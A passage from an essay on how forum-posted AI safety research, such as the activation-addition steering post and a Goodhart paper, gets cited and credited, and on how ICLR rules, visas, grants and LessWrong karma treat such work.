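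*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which introduced a similar method for making a model's answers more truthful, cites the post itself. The reference gives no website or address. It misspells Lisa Thiergart's surname and lists Monte MacDiarmid as "M, M.", presumably because his forum name didn't include his surname. A program that matches names would not credit him with this citation. The same reference list includes two other forum posts and names the forum for only one of them.

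Other papers cite the arXiv version. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), which Turner co-wrote, credits "Turner et al. (2023)'s Activation Addition" and lists its weaknesses, including that it did not work consistently across behaviours. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) still uses the first title. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses the second title and dates it 2023, while *Angular Steering* (2025) dates it October 2024. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) cites the work as "Turner et al., 2024".

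Turner and his co-authors encouraged the switch by linking to the preprint in a note on the post. Indexes can also combine citations under the two arXiv titles, because both share an arXiv number and DOI. A citation of the post has neither, so an index may leave it out of the total.

The dates matter more, because they affect who seems to have had the idea first. The post came out in May 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention* in June and *Activation Addition* in August. Turner's group was therefore first by a few weeks if its work is dated from the post, but second by two months if it is dated from arXiv. A reader who sees only "October 2024" would place its work more than a year after the other paper. Turner and colleagues write that the two groups developed their methods independently, so neither owes the other credit for the idea, but a historian relying on some of these references would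 get the order wrong.

In the comments on the steering post, Dan Hendrycks defended dating a work from when a paper of standard length first appears on arXiv. He wrote that researchers usually do this, and that otherwise people would race to post snippets before doing careful science. This convention is a reasonable way to discourage premature claims, but it is a bad way to establish what somebody knew in May 2023, which the post's timestamp and revision history can show.

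The byline also changed when the post became a paper. The arXiv version added Gavin Leech, and a later revision added Juan J. Vazquez. MacDiarmid is second in the reference to the post but last on the paper. *ActAdd Steering Language Models without Optimization*, the forum announcement of the paper, describes contributions that a citation to "Turner et al." doesn't show. David Udell wrote the post on which the paper was based, MacDiarmid ran additional experiments, Thiergart helped manage the project, and Turner coordinated the work and secured funding. Leech was the technical writer, and his web page for *Activation Addition* records 190 hours of his work.

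References can also split one person's work between two names. *Angular Steering* lists the first author of the Llama 2 paper as Nina Rimsky, while *Belief Dynamics* cites it as "Panickssery et al., 2024". She has published under both surnames. This problem is familiar to authors who change their names, and forum usernames also cause it.

### What these cases can't show

The Goodhart and steering papers both attracted citations after their authors put them on arXiv, but arXiv may not have caused most of those citations. Authors are more likely to turn their best posts into papers, and those posts would probably have attracted more attention anyway. Before the steering paper existed, one reader had called the post it was based on the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen.

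Turning the posts into papers also changed the work. The steering paper added tests on standard benchmarks, and the Goodhart paper divided some of the four mechanisms into subtypes and described them mathematically. Someone who cites either paper may be using material that wasn't in the post. The six papers that cite the steering work are only examples, so they can't show what share of its citations went to the post.

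Manheim's three papers come slightly closer to a fair test, because he pushed for at least two of the conversions himself instead of waiting to see which posts became popular. One of the three did well, but three papers on very different subjects are too few to draw a conclusion from. A better study would match converted and unconverted posts by subject, age and popularity before conversion, then count citations to every version.

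### Where formal records matter

Citations and publications matter most when a decision-maker can't judge the research directly. ICLR's organisers write that peer review helps institutions allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, because the impact of research often becomes clear only years later.

ICLR 2027 has the clearest rule, and forum posts don't count under it. An author can appear on only one submission that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. To qualify, a person needs a paper accepted by one of 25 listed conferences and journals, such as NeurIPS, ACL or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The list doesn't include LessWrong or arXiv. If authors exceed the limit, ICLR rejects the excess papers at random.

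The Goodhart paper is an arXiv preprint, so it would not qualify Manheim or Garrabrant, however many people cite it. The Llama 2 steering paper appeared in ACL's 2024 proceedings, so it would qualify all six of its authors, including Turner. Someone whose only publication was *Activation Addition* would still be a newcomer by ICLR's definition.

ICLR introduced the limit because it has too few reviewers. About 20% of submissions in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. ICLR rejected a quarter of these without a full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of submissions with one, though it says many of them were excellent. The rule will hold back some good work, and ICLR admits that it may affect experienced researchers who have published in other fields.

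A newcomer can get around the limit by working with someone who qualifies. That could lead to useful mentoring, but ICLR worries that qualified reviewers will accept "gift authorships" on papers they did nothing for. The newcomer would then have to share credit with a stranger to submit a second paper. ICLR will announce its decisions on 9 December 2026, so it is too early to know how many people the limit has hurt.

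An author can post work on LessWrong for comments and still try for a publication that earns academic credit, since ICLR allows submissions that have already appeared on websites without peer review.

The US O-1A visa is for people with extraordinary ability in fields such as science. Applicants without a major international award must meet at least three of eight criteria, one of which is having written scholarly articles in professional journals or other major media. A forum post is weak evidence for this, because LessWrong isn't a journal and an official may never have heard of it. The post could support a different criterion, original contributions of major significance, especially if well-known researchers write letters explaining how they used it. Authors who post under a pseudonym would also have to prove that they wrote the post.

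The US National Science Foundation asks grant applicants for a short list of research "products", which must be citable and accessible but don't have to be publications. A forum post can meet these requirements, although reviewers decide how much weight to give it. Funders within the AI safety community are more likely to have read the post, which may explain why some researchers see little need to write papers.

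Employers have no common rule for crediting this kind of work. A university department may ask about journal and conference papers, or may let each committee member decide how much other work counts. AI companies can be more flexible. Anthropic's careers page has encouraged applicants to put independent research or an insightful blog post at the top of their résumés. That gives people with good posts an informal chance with one employer, but the next may want a publication list.

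### The "Publish or perish" debate

In March 2023 David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, argued on the Alignment Forum that researchers outside academia should write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine learning venues. People had told him that this would take a lot of effort and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Krueger answered that they were ignoring people they hadn't met, some of whom might have valuable expertise. He suggested funders could require publications. A reader replied that thousands of people already face that requirement, and asked what adding a dozen more would change.

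Krueger also offered what he called a cynical explanation. An author who doesn't publish has a "moat", because other people have to come to that author to work on the subject and better-qualified competitors are less likely to appear. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives. One commenter objected that nobody needs permission to read a free forum post, which is often easier to get than a journal article. Another thought tedious formatting was a much more likely explanation than a wish to avoid competition, and added that forum authors are the ones at risk, because others can take their ideas and get the recognition. The moat theory also fits badly with cases like the steering post, whose method and code are both public.

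Steven Byrnes, who wrote the series on brain-like AI that arXiv rejected, argued against a general push to publish. He thought that preparing conference papers could halve the time some researchers spend on research or, worse, steer them towards subjects suited to conferences. He also pointed out that academics split results across papers and exaggerate their originality to improve their publication records, an example of Goodhart's law.

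Byrnes believed he had reached far more neuroscientists by reading their papers and talking to them than he would have by publishing in their journals. One author told him he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read a particular paper in detail. Even a peer-reviewed paper can go unread, but Byrnes contacts other researchers much more actively than most people do, so his experience may not be typical.

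Manheim made that point in reply. He also noted that Byrnes has a PhD, while early-career researchers without one may struggle to be taken seriously if they have no formal record. He argued that individuals tend to publish too little because other people get most of the benefit. In his view, researchers can easily convince themselves they are making progress when a reviewer would quickly show that someone else had already done the work. He recommended starting with arXiv, which brings many of the benefits of publication without the burden of formal review.

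Byrnes and Manheim each accepted part of the other's argument. Byrnes agreed that somebody has to explain alignment research to outsiders, but thought academics were already doing it. Manheim agreed that writing for reviewers has drawbacks. Byrnes's advice is probably right for a researcher with a secure income and good contacts. A newcomer who may need to change employers or countries has a better reason to follow Manheim's.

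**Can comments replace reviewers?** In the comments on the steering post, Hendrycks complained that it gave too little space to related work. This was partly because the post's layout had made him miss most of that section. He was looking for *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, an earlier paper on changing a model's behaviour by adding and subtracting differences between its weights before and after extra training. The post mentioned it only in a footnote. LessWrong's Oliver Habryka counted about ten related works and thought that was plenty.

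Turner and his co-authors moved the references out of footnotes, added headings and wrote a paragraph comparing their method with task arithmetic. Another commenter still thought they were presenting a well-explored idea as new, and worried that experts had stopped raising such objections on LessWrong because of how people responded. In this case the academics behind the earlier work stood to lose credit, since forum readers who didn't know it might have assumed that Turner's group had invented the whole approach.

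Several commenters also wanted an experiment comparing the two methods, and one likened this to a peer reviewer's request. But commenters can't require an experiment before publication. A later version of *Activation Addition*, written for ICLR 2025, compared the method with several others, though not with task arithmetic. On one benchmark the method reduced toxic text by 20%, compared with 29% for the best method, and on another by 6%, compared with 37%. Turner and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim to have the best results, explaining that stronger methods had since come out.

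The comments improved the credit given to earlier work while people were still reading the post. The more demanding tests took much longer and came with a conference submission. An author can get both, but has to write the work up twice.

### Karma and links

Forums have their own ways of giving credit. On LessWrong, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. Votes from members with more karma count for more. Posts earn karma within hours, while a citation can take a year. Karma also lets newcomers build a reputation without a degree or an employer.

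In *Benito's Shortform Feed*, Benito announced a feature that turns a member's profile into something like a visual CV. Each post or comment appears as a diamond. Green diamonds get darker with more karma, up to 100 for posts and 50 for comments. Gold diamonds mark posts that moderators have featured or that did well in the annual review. These are probably the most useful to an employer, since they show that people singled out the work instead of just voting for it.

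Karma has weaknesses as a measure of research. A funny post about a popular subject can get more karma than a difficult proof that few people understand. Older posts may have had fewer possible voters, and a post's total doesn't show how much each co-author contributed.

Links from one post to another are closer to citations, because they show that somebody used or discussed the work. GreaterWrong lists eleven links to Jan Brauner's post about putting forum research on arXiv. Two are from copies of the same weekly newsletter on different forums, and four are from comments, so a careful count might be ten or fewer. That count would still leave out links from company blogs and papers. A link, like a citation, may also come from somebody who thinks the post is wrong.

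Measures such as karma work well among people who know the forums. A researcher hiring for a safety organisation can tell whether 150 karma is a lot for a technical post, but a visa officer can't. To persuade people outside the field, an author would do better to show that a named researcher built on the post than to report its karma.

### Who bears the cost?

Independent researchers usually have the most to lose. Without a well-known employer, they depend more on a record that strangers can check, and they often have to convert their posts without pay. The Goodhart conversion took a hundred hours, more than two weeks of full-time work. They may also need to find an arXiv endorser, and ICLR's limit affects them if they have no qualified co-author. Manheim managed without an affiliation, but he already had skills and contacts that many newcomers lack.

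Junior staff may have their names on a well-known work without anyone noticing. A reference that credits "Anthropic" or "Turner et al." leaves out the person who spent a month on the experiments or the writing. A contributions list like the one for the steering paper helps, because junior staff can show it to an employer. Adding one to a forum post takes almost no effort.

Academics already write papers as part of their job, so turning a post into a paper adds less to their workload. But they risk spending months on forum posts that a promotion committee then ignores. They can also lose credit to forum authors who don't know the academic literature, as Hendrycks feared would happen with task arithmetic.

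Senior employees of famous labs probably lose the least credit, because people read their work wherever it appears and their colleagues know who did it. A citation may give the company's name instead of theirs, but that name also helps them get their next job. A student who follows their example and leaves a good result on a website may lose much more.
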